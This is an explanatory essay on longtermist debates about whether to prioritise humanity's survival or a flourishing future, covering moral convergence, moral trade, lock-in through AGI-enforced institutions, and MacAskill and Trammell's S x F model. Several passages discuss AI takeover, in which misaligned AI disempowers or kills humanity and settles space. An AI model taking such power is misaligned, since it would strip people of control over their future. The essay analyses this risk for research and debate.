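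Someone unsure which theory is right could average them. With equal confidence in one linear view and two bounded ones, common-sense utopia has an average value of 0.53, just enough to be mostly great. MacAskill and Moorhouse reject this method because it makes a theory's influence depend on the size of the universe. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the universe we could affect was over a billion times larger than they had thought. Under this method, that discovery would have cut the linear view's influence on ordinary decisions by a factor of more than a billion.

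The methods they prefer give linear views more influence, which makes the average fussier. A footnote in MacAskill's edition gives the counterargument that a linear view should have most of its influence in worlds where far more value is possible than in ours, and so very little here. Philosophers have not settled this, so easygoing views could have more influence than the title *No Easy Eutopia* implies.

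### Convergence on the right values

A narrow target matters less if people aim at it. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aeroplane, but aeroplanes are common because engineers try to build them. *Beyond Existential Risk* compares the hopeful view of moral progress to a planet's gravity, which captures any object that comes close enough. On this view, a civilisation good enough to achieve 1% of the possible value might go on to achieve 90%. The range of starting points that lead to the same end is called that end's "basin of attraction".

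For this to happen, most people with power would have to find out what is truly valuable and be motivated to bring it about. They would need to want to do what is best, whatever that turns out to be, which philosophers call wanting the good *de dicto*. Someone who would keep fighting poverty even after learning that something else mattered more lacks this motivation. A surprising number of people who read drafts of *Convergence and Compromise* thought that even a global dictator would have a good chance of reaching a mostly-great future in this way. But a dictator might learn what is valuable and not care, or might avoid moral arguments for fear of being persuaded.

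Present agreement about health, wealth and freedom is weak evidence of convergence, because these things are useful for almost any goal. People have also done very little moral reflection so far, so their views could be close now even if more reflection would drive them far apart. MacAskill's edition models reflection as a random walk, in which the expected distance between two people's views grows with the square root of time, so a hundred times as much reflection would leave them ten times as far apart. But the model assumes that reflection doesn't tend to lead people towards the truth, which is the point in dispute.

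Past moral progress is better evidence, but much of it happened because the victims could protest. Chickens cannot organise, and companies could design digital minds that never complain. People who will exist only if we create them cannot object to being left out.

#### Whether great wealth would make people altruistic

Another argument for convergence concerns how very rich people spend their money. Suppose a person's preferences take the form

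U = f(x) + g(y)

where x is spending on themselves and y is spending on moral goods. Extra self-interested spending brings less and less benefit, so f flattens out, while g rises in a straight line. For example, let f(x) be the natural logarithm of x and g(y) be y divided by a million, with both in dollars. An extra dollar of personal spending then adds 1/x, and an extra dollar for moral goods always adds one millionth. The two are equal when x is $1 million. With $100,000, this person gives nothing away. With $1 billion, they keep $1 million and give away 99.9%, even though their concern for morality is no stronger than before.

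After AGI, society's main decision-makers could be millions or billions of times richer than today's. If nearly everyone has at least a weak preference for doing good, nearly all resources could go to moral ends.

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept part of this. They expect most resources to serve the preferences whose returns diminish most slowly, but those preferences need not be moral ones. Someone might want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000 years, or want to own as many galaxies as possible. Rivals who each want to own the most galaxies would never have enough. Others might have strong but mistaken ideals and use their galaxies to build temples to their god.

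They also point out that the world's billionaires, whose combined wealth is about $16 trillion, give away around $50 billion a year, or roughly 6% of what that wealth would earn at a 5% return. But billionaires reinvest most of their returns, and MacAskill's edition estimates that philanthropy may make up 20% to 50% of what they spend. Their behaviour is therefore weaker evidence against the argument than it seems from the 6% figure. The argument also concerns people far richer than today's billionaires.

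#### Whether reflection would bring people together

The outlook is better for people who already want to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be. They have reason to treat one another's conclusions as evidence, so they might come to agree by pooling what they know, even if they began far apart. Superintelligent AI could also help to correct the factual mistakes and faulty reasoning that cause much moral disagreement.

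This argument is strong if there are objective moral truths to discover. People who disagree about a fact can learn from each other because the same evidence bears on both their beliefs. But if morality depends on what each person would want after ideal reflection, one person's conclusion may be evidence only about that person. Even two committed utilitarians would have to agree on which experiences are best and which physical structures produce them most efficiently. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare relying on shared human preferences for such agreement to expecting two people to pick the same needle from an astronomically large haystack.

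Objective moral truths might not be enough either, because the correct morality could seem so alien that people refused to follow it. Few people today seem to want the good *de dicto*, that is, to want to do what is good, whatever that turns out to be. Politicians usually choose advisers who share their outlook, and someone buying a birthday present for their partner would probably ignore an argument that a stranger had an equal claim to the money. There is therefore good reason to expect that pooling evidence would lead a morally curious minority to agree, but much less reason to expect this of everyone who holds power.

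### Moral trade and threats

A minority might be enough if it can bargain. Ord's *Moral Trade* defines moral trade as an exchange of goods or services between people with different moral views that leaves each side thinking the world is better or its own obligations are better satisfied. For example, if Annie cares most about recycling and Bob about litter, Bob can agree to recycle in return for Annie not littering. Tomasik's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (2013) had made a similar case for groups that compete for power, which may expect to do better by compromising than by fighting for everything.

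Deals over space resources could bring enormous gains. Suppose most people want a common-sense utopia and a few are total utilitarians. The majority could take the Milky Way and leave the other galaxies to the minority, and each group would get almost everything it wants. Superintelligent AI could help find and negotiate such deals and ensure that both sides keep them.

Trade works best when groups want different things. Two groups that both want as many galaxies as possible, for different purposes, have little to exchange. They might still find a use of resources that satisfies both, such as a society of blissful and wise beings, but this is unlikely if each has a very specific idea of the best use. If the correct moral view is linear, much therefore depends on how many resources its supporters control at the start. MacAskill and Moorhouse guess that altruists will be about ten times as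 common among people with roughly linear preferences as in the whole population. If one person in a thousand is an altruist, only one in a hundred people with roughly linear preferences would be, and the altruists would still have to agree among themselves.

Trade also requires many groups to keep some power. A small ruling group may include nobody with the right values, and a majority could ban what a minority values most. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* compares such a ban to present bans on MDMA and psychedelic drugs, which a hedonist might consider the best goods money can buy.

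Threats are more dangerous because they can make the future worse than it would have been if the groups had never met. If Bob cares about animals and Alice does not, she can threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless he hands over resources. He then either loses the resources or risks her carrying out the threat. People with good values may be especially vulnerable, since they are less likely to make such threats themselves.

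Carrying out threats could ruin the future even if it used only a modest share of resources. Suppose 10% of resources go into carrying out threats and the other 90% produce good things. MacAskill tentatively thinks bad things such as suffering should count for 4 to 10 times as much as comparable good ones. With a weight of 4, the future has a value of 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. With a weight of 10, its value is 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, which is worse than extinction.

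The next table gives Forethought's judgments of whether trade would lead to a mostly-great future, assuming some people hold the correct moral view and act on it.

| If the correct moral view is | With some threats carried out | Without such threats |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded, subtracting bad from good first, with bad things not weighing heavily | Likely | Likely |
| Bounded, subtracting bad from good first, with bad things weighing heavily | Unlikely | Likely |
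| Bounded, counting good and bad separately | Unlikely | Likely |
| Linear, with bad things not weighing heavily | Uncertain | Unlikely unless other groups' aims are compatible |
| Linear, with bad things weighing heavily | Unlikely | Unlikely unless other groups' aims are compatible |

Preventing threats would therefore help on several quite different moral views, so it is a more robust aim than promoting any one of them. How to prevent threats is an open problem. MacAskill and Moorhouse say they have not studied it closely, and that researchers publish little about it because learning about threats can make people more likely to use them.

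These arguments led MacAskill to raise his estimate of how good the future will be if humanity survives. In *What We Owe the Future*, he put its expected value at less than 1% of what it might be. He moved closer to 10% after coming across some of the arguments about convergence and trade, then settled on 5% to 10% after studying them further. The estimate is a judgment, not the output of a model. It is compatible with a fairly good chance of success, since a 10% chance of the best feasible future and a 90% chance of one worth almost nothing would have an expected value of about 10%.

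### Objections to aiming at the best future

In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* on the EA Forum, where Moorhouse answered questions about the essays, one participant accepted that the target is narrow but doubted that people should aim for it. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare eutopia to a small island that an expedition hopes to reach. The participant preferred to think of society as a ship already moving through better and worse waters, and wanted to improve the ship. If the expedition will probably miss the island, steady improvements may do more good than a plan that helps only if the expedition arrives.

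The two pictures differ less in practice than they seem to. In his introduction to the series, MacAskill writes that we should act as if we have almost no idea what the best futures would look like, and that committing to one vision now would be a great mistake. His more immediate goal is viatopia, a state of society in which existential risk is low, many moral views can flourish, and people make major decisions thoughtfully. Much of that amounts to improving the ship. The two approaches conflict when a society could settle permanently into a very good state that rules out a much better one. The participant might accept that, but MacAskill would want to keep the better future possible.

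The scale can also mislead. Moorhouse said in the thread that the framing may have a "missing mood". A future with one ten-thousandth of the best feasible value could be a version of our world with all the harm and pain removed, or something far better, even though the number makes it sound barren. The joy and freedom in it would be real and could dwarf all the good people have enjoyed so far. A low score means a missed opportunity, and someone who thinks losing a wonderful world is worse than failing to reach a better one has a reason to put survival first.

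Another participant argued that future people will probably differ so much from us that we should expect the future to be neutral on average. Moorhouse described several ways to be more hopeful. A person might trust the processes that guide the future to converge on what is truly valuable. Or they might be satisfied if their own part of the universe goes well and the rest contains nothing morally repugnant. He thought the essays made these positions harder to hold but "not totally doomed".

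The same participant complained that the series assumes the future will be good overall. Moorhouse agreed that it does not discuss negative futures, and said this was to keep the argument focused, not because he or MacAskill thought them unlikely or unimportant. MacAskill also concentrates on the upside because he expects missed opportunities to be more common than the creation of bad things, and because he thinks risks of astronomical suffering are hard to reduce, though he is far from certain that these risks deserve lower priority.

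Leaving these futures out still affects the estimate. If there is a 5% chance of a future as bad as the best feasible future is good, and the other surviving futures average 10% of the best feasible future's value, the overall average falls to 4.5%. Preventing the bad outcome would then add more value than raising the average of the other futures from 10% to 15%.

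## Whether changes short of catastrophe can last

If a surviving humanity would probably fall far short of a near-best future, longtermists have a reason to improve that future, but only if something they do now will still matter in the very long run. Hutchinson thinks the effects of our actions strongly tend to "wash out", often within a few years and especially over centuries and millennia. MacAskill defines an action's effects as washed out by a certain date if the action makes at most a negligible predictable difference to how good things are afterwards. Extinction looks like a clear exception, because if humans died out in the next decade, they would still be extinct in a trillion years.

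History gives some support to the view that only extinction has lasting effects. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, cites Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich", which lasted 12 years, and the Aztec empire, which lasted about a century. If the view is right, longtermists should concentrate on survival, however disappointing they expect the future to be.

### What washing out would mean for AI safety

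MacAskill first replies, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), that this objection would also undermine one of longtermists' usual priorities. An AI that disempowered or even killed humanity would probably build a growing civilisation of its own. Anyone who thinks an AI takeover would be bad for the long run must therefore judge that the AI's civilisation would be worse than ours. MacAskill sees no strong reason to allow that judgment while refusing to judge whether American or Chinese dominance after AGI would be better. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that a consistent sceptic would aim only to ensure that some civilisation originating with humans survives, and would not work on AI alignment.

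A sceptic could answer that human-directed futures resemble one another far more than they resemble AI-directed ones. MacAskill replies that human-directed futures probably also differ enormously in value, a claim that depends on his earlier argument that near-best futures are a narrow target. His reply shows that some people's priorities are inconsistent, but not that anyone can predict the effects of smaller changes.

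Even human extinction might not leave our part of the universe empty. If most other mammals survived, MacAskill puts the chance that another species would eventually build a technological civilisation at over 50%. If no species did, he thinks there is about a 50% chance that aliens would settle the region. With both chances at 50%, the region would stay empty in only a quarter of cases. If the replacements were as good as we are, preventing extinction would be worth 75% less than it first appears. He adds that whatever killed all humans might well also damage the Earth's long-term habitability, making a successor species less likely.

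In his May 2026 reply to Hutchinson, MacAskill put the chance of an event by 2100 that keeps life from Earth from ever reaching the stars at under 1%, and the chance of one that meaningfully affects the long-term value of Earth-originating civilisation at over 50%. The gap between these estimates depends heavily on how he classifies AI takeover. He expects AI to settle the stars in essentially every takeover, so the risk of takeover adds almost nothing to the first estimate but counts fully towards the second. If the chance of a takeover were 10%, close to Ord's figure for an AI catastrophe, and the AI failed to spread in a tenth of those cases, that alone would bring the first estimate to 1%. Someone who thinks that machines without experiences are not life in any sense that matters might put the first estimate at 10%.

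MacAskill claims that a takeover would usually leave some humans alive, because keeping them alive would take so few of the AIs' resources. He estimates that all of present civilisation needs only one part in ten trillion of the solar system's resources. The AIs might spare people out of nostalgia, to keep a promise that had won some humans over, or to experiment on them. One commenter, Linch, mostly agreed but expected a more extreme outcome, with either under 5% or over 95% of people dying. If Tristan Katz is right that disempowerment would most likely end in extinction, AI safety does prevent human extinction in the ordinary sense. The 1% estimate could still be right, because it depends on the AI's expansion rather than on human survival. Another commenter, Jari, challenged that estimate, asking whether it allowed for mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules) before AGI,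 or for new technologies that make it easier to destroy the world.

The 50% estimate is also a weak answer to the worry about washing out, because it includes events whose effects nobody could foresee. MacAskill said that the chance of a *predictable* effect is lower, though not by enough to change his view, and gave no figure. He comes closer to one in his essay, where he expects events this century to settle about a third of the variance in the future's value (a measure of how widely the possible values are spread), with most of that third depending on events other than extinction or AI takeover. More than a sixth of the variance would then depend on events that an exclusive focus on survival would ignore, though this estimate is also a personal judgment.

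### How a society could become permanent

MacAskill's main argument is that the causes of past upheaval may soon disappear. History may be like a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably while the wheel spins, then settles in one slot. Rulers have always died, had successors with different values, and faced rebellions, foreign enemies and new inventions. Advanced AI could remove each of these sources of change.

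*AGI and Lock-in* defines a feature of the world as locked in once an event has greatly reduced the uncertainty about how that feature will turn out in the long run. Society can keep changing under this definition. For example, a country's rise to world dominance could largely determine where civilisation ends up, even if the country's government changes many times afterwards.

A dominant country or alliance might use AGI to try to make its constitution permanent. It would train an AGI to understand and enforce the constitution, and build its military and police AIs to obey it. It would store copies of the AGI in many places, and load an original copy whenever a dispute arose or newer systems might have drifted from their purpose. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what the US Constitution means. Copying also protects against accidental damage. If each of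 five copies independently has a 1% chance of corruption, the chance that most of them are corrupt is about one in 100,000. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that such an institution could last for at least millions of years if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up, though they don't claim that this will probably happen.

**Very long-lived rulers.** If Stalin had been able to upload his mind, he could have lived indefinitely and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Rulers who chose to die could still design successors, or whole populations, to share their values. The historical evidence on how much longer lives would matter is mixed. *AGI and Lock-in* cites Bryan Caplan's view that succession was by far the largest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. It also cites Anders Sandberg's analysis,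 which indicates that without ageing the average dictator would have stayed in power only four years longer. Immortality may therefore do little for a ruler who can still lose a war or a coup, so long-lived rulers would probably also need loyal AI forces to stay in power.

The first group to settle a star system may be able to hold it against much stronger attackers. MacAskill thinks this is more likely than not, though he is not confident. Defenders could see attackers coming from light-years away, while attackers could aim only at where the defenders' resources had been years before. Defenders could also surround the system with dust, which is devastating to anything travelling near the speed of light, or threaten to destroy whatever the attackers wanted. The way the stars are first divided, whether by auction or first arrival, could then influence who owns them indefinitely. MacAskill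 does not count secure borders alone as lock-in, because ideas could still spread across them.

None of these mechanisms has to work perfectly at the start. A government that is secure for 10 years could use them to secure the next 20, then the next 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If h(t) is the risk of losing power at time t, the chance of keeping it until time T is

S(T) = exp(−∫₀ᵀ h(t) dt)

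The regime has some chance of lasting forever if the integral stays finite as T grows, which requires the risk to fall faster than 1/t. But a regime can last an extremely long time without meeting that condition. Suppose the first period lasts ten years, each later period is twice as long as the one before, and the regime has a 10% chance of falling in each. It will fall eventually, but it has a 12% chance of surviving 20 periods, or more than ten million years. It is uncertain whether any government could keep the risk at 10% per period as the periods grew from decades to millennia.

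MacAskill and Assadi consider lock-in this century at least as likely as extinction.

### Sources of change that might remain

An AGI that runs a society for millions of years has to keep learning, and what it learns could change its aims. Humans seem to store their values as a mixture of habits, intuitions and patterns of thought, and *AGI and Lock-in* acknowledges that AGI systems might do the same. The paper's proposed remedies include resetting systems regularly, asking fresh copies of the original to judge hard cases, and taking majority votes among copies with different experiences. As a last resort, the institution could ban any reasoning that might change its values, even if this halted philosophy. The paper concludes that an institution could more likely than not eliminate this drift, but it makes this claim less confidently than its claims about storing information and defeating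 rivals. If honest reflection always led to the same conclusions, only institutions that refused to reflect could preserve values that differed from those conclusions.

Competition could also make lasting change difficult. One reader of *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, the summary MacAskill posted on LessWrong of his essay, argued that redesigning minds would work like faster evolution, so people who fixed their values forever would lose to those who could still adapt. This objection is strong if many powers compete on roughly equal terms, but much weaker if one power can stop rivals from arming or if star systems are easy to defend. Another reader expected immortality and self-modification to produce more variety, since people get bored and want to explore. That reader also thought settlements many light-years apart could not stay in close enough contact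 to keep a common culture.

New technology has often overturned old powers, and Hutchinson points out that advanced AI will bring unusually fast technological change. MacAskill expects that change to end at "technological maturity", when society has discovered nearly everything it can. Both could be right if the upheaval comes first and the stability later. A reform passed today would then have to survive the upheaval before anything could make it permanent. MacAskill thinks even old institutions could do this. The American founders' liberal values have lasted for about 250 years, and could last far longer if the United States wins the race to superintelligence and builds them into institutions enforced by AGI.

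The same question of timing arises in space. OscarD, a commenter on Hutchinson's post, thought the first expansion to other galaxies would probably lock in the values of whoever launched it. Hutchinson expected faster probes to overtake the early ones. Forethought estimates that minutes or hours of the sun's energy could send small craft at close to light speed to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies. A probe travelling at 99% of light speed to a star 100 light-years away would arrive about a year after a beam of light, so a rival would have to leave within about a year of the probe's launch to overtake it. For a galaxy a million light-years away, the margin would be about 10,000 years. Hutchinson's objection is therefore weak for nearby stars but stronger for distant galaxies, which hold most of the resources, unless the first probes travel even closer to light speed.

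Vasco Grilo raised a different problem, which would remain even if permanent changes were common. Even if the European Union's ban on battery cages for hens lasts forever, a campaigner who helped to pass it may have brought it forward by only a few years, because the EU would probably have banned the cages eventually. He estimated 3 to 10 years. His argument is persuasive when reformers can always try again, but a lock-in would set a deadline. If the deadline were equally likely to fall at any time in the next 50 years, bringing a reform forward by five years would give it a 10% chance of meeting a deadline it would otherwise have missed.

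### Whether preventing extinction lasts

Preventing extinction this decade also has little long-run effect if humanity dies out soon afterwards. Ben Millwood made this point to Hutchinson, who had already acknowledged it in the original post. Millwood argued that saving humanity has an enormous effect on the far future only if extinction risk is high now and later becomes permanently very low.

Thorstad worked out the mathematics in *High risk, low reward*. Suppose each century of human life has value v and every century carries the same extinction risk r. If humanity survives this century, the expected value of this century and all later ones is v/r, or five centuries' worth at a risk of 20%. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f raises the chance of survival by f × r. The gain is therefore

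f × r × v/r = f × v

The r cancels, so whether this century's risk was 20% or 2%, halving it is worth half a century of human life and eliminating it is worth only one century.

The result changes if humanity is passing through a short "time of perils". The table shows the value, in centuries of human life, of cutting this century's risk by a tenth if the risk is 20% per century during that period.

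| Risk per century afterwards | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 dangerous centuries | 50 dangerous centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

The values would be higher if later centuries were better or more populous than ours. But the case for putting survival first still depends on the danger ending soon and the risk staying very low afterwards.

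Thorstad doubts that growing wisdom or wealth would bring this about. For example, uniting every country would make the largest ones at most about 20 times more concerned about extinction, because each already contains at least a twentieth of humanity. In a footnote, he sets aside the possibility that AI could put civilisation under a single entity capable of managing every risk. For longtermists who expect superintelligence soon, this is probably the most natural reason to think the danger will end. But an entity that could hold risk near zero for millions of years would have much the same powers as MacAskill's permanent constitution, and could preserve much besides human life.

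Keeping the risk low by agreement would also restrict later generations. In his paper on the mathematics of existential risk, Thorstad notes that each generation bears only a tiny part of the harm of extinction and cannot punish its successors for recklessness. If the target is an average risk of one in a million and the present generation runs a risk of one in ten, 100,000 later generations would have to run no risk to make up for it. He asks whether such coordination is feasible and what means people may ethically use to bind descendants who had no say in the agreement.

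Space settlement might make humanity safer without a central authority, because no single disaster could reach every settlement. Millwood answered that the distances between settlements would give our ideas and social structures a similar chance of lasting. He granted that someone could reasonably think only humanity's survival is likely to become permanent.

There is good reason to think survival would be easier to secure. Suppose there are 100 independent settlements, and each has a 10% chance of lasting for a billion years. Civilisation will almost certainly survive, because only one of them has to last. Now suppose all 100 last, but each has only a 10% chance of keeping the institutions it started with. On average, ten will keep them. A reform that would have made the whole future 5% better then makes it about 0.5% better, a tenfold reduction that doesn't apply to survival. But if longtermists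 could find such a reform and get it adopted, they would still gain as much as they would by permanently removing half a percentage point of extinction risk.

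## Comparing survival and flourishing in one model

Even if people can improve the future permanently, a donor still has to compare that work with preventing catastrophe. Forethought's *Supplement* (2025), by MacAskill and Philip Trammell, puts both into one formula:

EV ≈ S × F

EV is the expected value of the future. S, for Surviving, is the probability that nothing happens this century to lock us into a future of almost no value. F, for Flourishing, is the expected value of the future if we survive in this sense, as a fraction of the value of the best feasible future.

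To derive this, MacAskill and Trammell begin with the two ways the century can end:

EV = P(survival) × EV(given survival) + P(catastrophe) × EV(given catastrophe)

A catastrophe leaves a future worth about zero, so the second half can be ignored. Civilisation must also survive later centuries, but they assume that nothing we do now affects its chance of doing so. That chance therefore multiplies the value of every option by the same number and does not affect their ranking. MacAskill told a reader who raised the point that high risk in later centuries would reduce the value of raising S and of raising F in equal proportion.

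S accounts for every near-total loss of value, not only extinction. MacAskill and Trammell count a future as near-zero if its value is within 0.1 percentage points of zero, where 100% is the value of the best feasible future. If a superintelligence with worthless goals took over but left some humans alive, we would not have survived in this sense. If the AI went on to build a moderately good civilisation, we would have survived, and the lost value would lower F instead. MacAskill and Trammell considered separating futures by whether humans remain in control, but found that boundary too blurry.

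### How much room each has

The most that survival work could add is (1 − S)F, by raising S to 1. The most that flourishing work could add is S(1 − F), by raising F to 1. The difference between them is simple:

S(1 − F) − (1 − S)F = S − F

Improving flourishing can therefore add more value than improving survival whenever S is greater than F. MacAskill and Trammell use S = 0.8 and F = 0.1 as an illustration, which gives the future an expected value of 0.08. Removing all the risk would raise this to 0.10, a gain of 0.02. Making every surviving future as good as the best feasible one would raise it to 0.80, a gain of 0.72, or 36 times as much. Forethought notes in its introduction to the series that raising F from 0.1 to 0.125 would do as much good as eliminating the risk.

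Nobody expects to solve either problem completely, so small changes are a better guide to what to do next. Raising S by one percentage point increases the expected value from 0.080 to 0.081, while raising F by one percentage point increases it to 0.088. Survival work therefore has to raise S eight times as far per unit of effort to match flourishing work. If $1 billion of AI safety spending lowers the risk by 0.001 percentage points, as Greaves and MacAskill supposed, then $1 billion of flourishing work would match it by raising F by 0.000125 percentage points. Nobody has a good estimate of how far any project would raise F.

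MacAskill and Trammell prefer the ratio of 36 to the ratio of eight because it compares cutting each problem by the same fraction. Cutting the survival problem by one per cent raises S by 0.2 percentage points, while the same cut to the flourishing problem raises F by 0.9. They think reasonable estimates of S and F give ratios from 1.9 to 9,801, and settle on roughly 100.

The highest ratio comes from S = 0.99 and F = 0.01. Cutting the survival problem by 1% would then mean lowering the risk from 1% to 0.99%. Cutting the flourishing problem by 1% would mean raising F from 1% to 1.99%, which almost doubles the value of the future. It would be very surprising if these took similar amounts of effort, so such a large ratio has to be paired with a much lower estimate of how tractable flourishing is.

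A different example gives a sense of what F consists of. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *The Case For Trying To Make Good Futures Better*, imagines a 10% risk of extinction and, if humanity survives, a 10% chance of a near-best future. All other surviving futures are 1% as good. F is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01, or 10.9%, and eliminating extinction risk does as much good as raising the chance of a near-best future by about 1.2 percentage points. (The post, by a pseudonymous blogger who works for Forethought, gives 1.9%.)

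The possibility of aliens also lowers F, because the model counts only the difference that life from Earth makes. Suppose that aliens would otherwise use a fraction A of the resources we could use, that they would use them as well as we would, and that we would split any contested resources evenly. If f is the value we expect to create and f* the most we could create, then

F = (f − fA/2) / (f* − fA/2)

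With f = 0.1, f* = 1 and A = 0.5, F falls from 10% to 7.7%. Aliens also complicate S, because a worthless AI that spread through space would displace them. Its effect on the universe would then be strongly negative instead of near zero, and preventing it would technically become flourishing work. MacAskill and Trammell move the zero point for that comparison so that preventing such a takeover still counts as survival work, rather than using the reclassification to argue for flourishing work.

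### Where the conclusion changes

MacAskill (2025) announced the series on the EA Forum in *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, where he suggested that we may be closer to the "ceiling" on survival than on flourishing. Seth Herd, who works on AI alignment, took this to mean that survival was nearly assured and called it far too optimistic. MacAskill clarified that his example had a 20% risk of not surviving, and that with F at 10%, flourishing has more room for improvement than survival as long as that risk is below 90%. He added that the argument gets much weaker as the risk rises.

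The table reruns the example for readers with other estimates.

| S | F | Most that survival work could add | Most that flourishing work could add | Gain from one point of S | Gain from one point of F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.72 | 0.001 | 0.008 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.007 | 0.008 |
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.63 | 0.03 | 0.007 | 0.001 |

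Greg Colbourn is a donor who campaigns for a global moratorium on advanced AI. In the symposium that Tremlett hosted, he put the chance that misaligned superintelligence wipes out the biosphere this century at about 90% on the present course, which implies an S of about 0.1. If he shared MacAskill's view of F, survival work and flourishing work would have about equal room to improve the future. At any higher F, survival would come first.

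A reader might put F at 0.7 because they think value has a low ceiling, so that most happy futures are nearly as good as possible. With S still at 0.8, one percentage point of F is worth about 1.14 times as much as one of S, so even a small advantage in tractability would favour survival work. If F is above 0.8, a percentage point of S is worth more than one of F.

When F is very low, raising it can be worth more than eliminating even a 90% risk. Tyler John, a grantmaker on the symposium panel, asked Colbourn to suppose that the default surviving future is only a thousandth as good as the best attainable one. With S = 0.1 and F = 0.001, eliminating the risk multiplies expected value by 10, while securing the best future given survival multiplies it by 1,000. John gave the second figure as 100, apparently because his baseline was a default future that was certain to survive. Colbourn called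 the thousandfold gap arbitrary. He also argued that reaching the best future requires an aligned superintelligence, which nobody has shown to be possible.

### Neglectedness

MacAskill and Trammell expect flourishing to be more neglected than survival because most people strongly want to stay alive. The US government values a statistical life at about $10 million, based on what Americans will pay to reduce their risk of death. At that rate, the country should be willing to pay over $1 trillion to cut the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone in it by 0.1 percentage points. They think some of this demand will turn into money and political attention as the dangers become clearer, though they do not predict spending on that scale. They see almost no such demand for goals such as making good use of resources outside the solar system.

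Several people doubted the argument. Tremlett thought the government's figure was meant for comparing much smaller investments and was meaningless when applied to extinction. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah pointed out that people often fail to protect themselves when doing so takes foresight. For example, they spend more on local sports teams than on anti-ageing research, though ageing kills nearly everyone who lives long enough. MacAskill answered that people care far more about dying in the next ten years, so a high risk would require many company employees and politicians to fail to act in their own interests.

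David Mathers, another commenter, replied that a race between companies could produce that result without much irrationality. Each company may think stopping would achieve nothing because its rivals would carry on. If so, the demand for safety could stay latent for a long time, and survival work could remain more neglected than MacAskill expects.

The newer areas also differ in how neglected they are. Many people work against dictatorship, but very few work on preventing military coups carried out with AI. MacAskill and Trammell guess that flourishing as a whole is 10 to 100 times more neglected than survival, which roughly matches the current gap in resources.

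### Tractability

On tractability, MacAskill and Trammell concede that "if the case for work on Flourishing fails, it probably fails here". A lack of public demand leaves a problem neglected, but also makes support for a solution harder to win. Some people will resist. For example, companies and customers who profit from AI systems may not want those systems to have welfare rights, even if granting them is right.

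A single organisation can also do more alone to improve survival than to improve flourishing. A foundation can stockpile protective equipment or subsidise lamps that kill airborne germs, and a company can pay for alignment research. Work on AI rights and the division of space usually requires regulation, often across several countries. These questions may also arise late in an intelligence explosion, when AI could do most of the work and today's plans might be irrelevant. MacAskill and Trammell think some work on these questions could still be worthwhile even if its value should be discounted by 90%.

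Early action could even do harm. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* gives the example of a space treaty passed now that prevents people from adopting a better one later, written with the help of superintelligence. Such harm is a more serious problem than slow progress, because spending more on the treaty would make the future worse.

In reply, MacAskill and Trammell argue that tractability rarely varies as much as scale or neglectedness. Suppose each doubling of resources solves 10% of a typical problem. A problem ten times as tractable would be almost solved after one doubling, and few large, neglected problems are that easy. A problem a tenth as tractable would need ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources, for the same 10%. They conclude that most problems that seem tractable at all differ in tractability by no more than a factor of about 100. The argument is helpful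 for problems on which effort reliably brings progress, but we cannot use it to show that space governance is one of them.

They also point out that flourishing covers many separate problems, which are unlikely to all be hopeless. When almost nobody has worked on a problem, it makes sense to spend something on finding out whether progress is possible. Advocates might also meet little opposition on some questions, such as who should own resources around other stars, because so few people have taken sides.

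They guess that flourishing work is 10 to 100 times less tractable, which roughly cancels its advantage in neglectedness. Since they estimate 100 for scale, flourishing work should then do about 100 times as much good as survival work, yet they conclude only that it is at least "in the same ballpark". That caution is justified because their ranges allow very different results. Combining the least favourable ends gives 1.9 × 10 ÷ 100, so flourishing work would do about a fifth as much good as survival work. The most favourable ends give 9,801 × 100 ÷ 10, or about 98,000 times as much. Estimates this uncertain justify investigating flourishing work further, but they are a poor basis for dividing a budget.

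### The analogy with early AI safety

The history of work on AI takeover encourages MacAskill and Trammell most. MacAskill (2026) recalls in *Supplement* that a decade earlier there was almost nowhere to work on it or donate to it outside the Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early alignment group. He and Trammell were very sceptical that the work could succeed. Researchers then identified more promising approaches, progress in machine learning made the problem more concrete, and people founded dozens of organisations.

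Safety researchers could not experiment on superintelligence, so they studied what MacAskill and Trammell call "baby" versions of the problem. For example, they developed ways to examine the internal workings of present-day models, hoping the methods would work on stronger ones. People working on flourishing could similarly decide what values to give current AI systems before anyone has to choose a superintelligence's values, or help write rules for asteroid mining that set a precedent for dividing up other star systems.

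The history of AI safety is good evidence that a speculative field can grow, but weaker evidence that its work will succeed. A reader of Forethought's newsletter asked whether we are any safer than before. MacAskill and Trammell mostly describe AI safety's progress in terms of places to work and donate, which could multiply without lowering the risk. AI safety is also only one example, chosen because it grew, and other ideas that seemed equally speculative in 2015 may never have grown into fields.

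AI safety had advantages that some of the newer areas lack. It could appeal to people's fear of death, and MacAskill and Trammell acknowledge that much of flourishing has no equivalent appeal. It also had many years to develop, whereas they think work in the most neglected areas looks better if AGI is at least three years away. The analogy with AI safety is strongest for AI character and AI tools for reasoning, because researchers can test both on existing systems, and weakest for space governance, where a mining treaty might bear very little resemblance to the eventual problem.

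### Correlation between S and F

The model treats one percentage point of S as worth F. This can be wrong if the worlds that need saving are unusually good or bad in other ways. MacAskill and Trammell imagine that we are equally likely to live in either of two worlds.

| | Well-run world | Badly run world |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the future, given survival | 19% | 1% |
| Risk of catastrophe | 2% | 38% |

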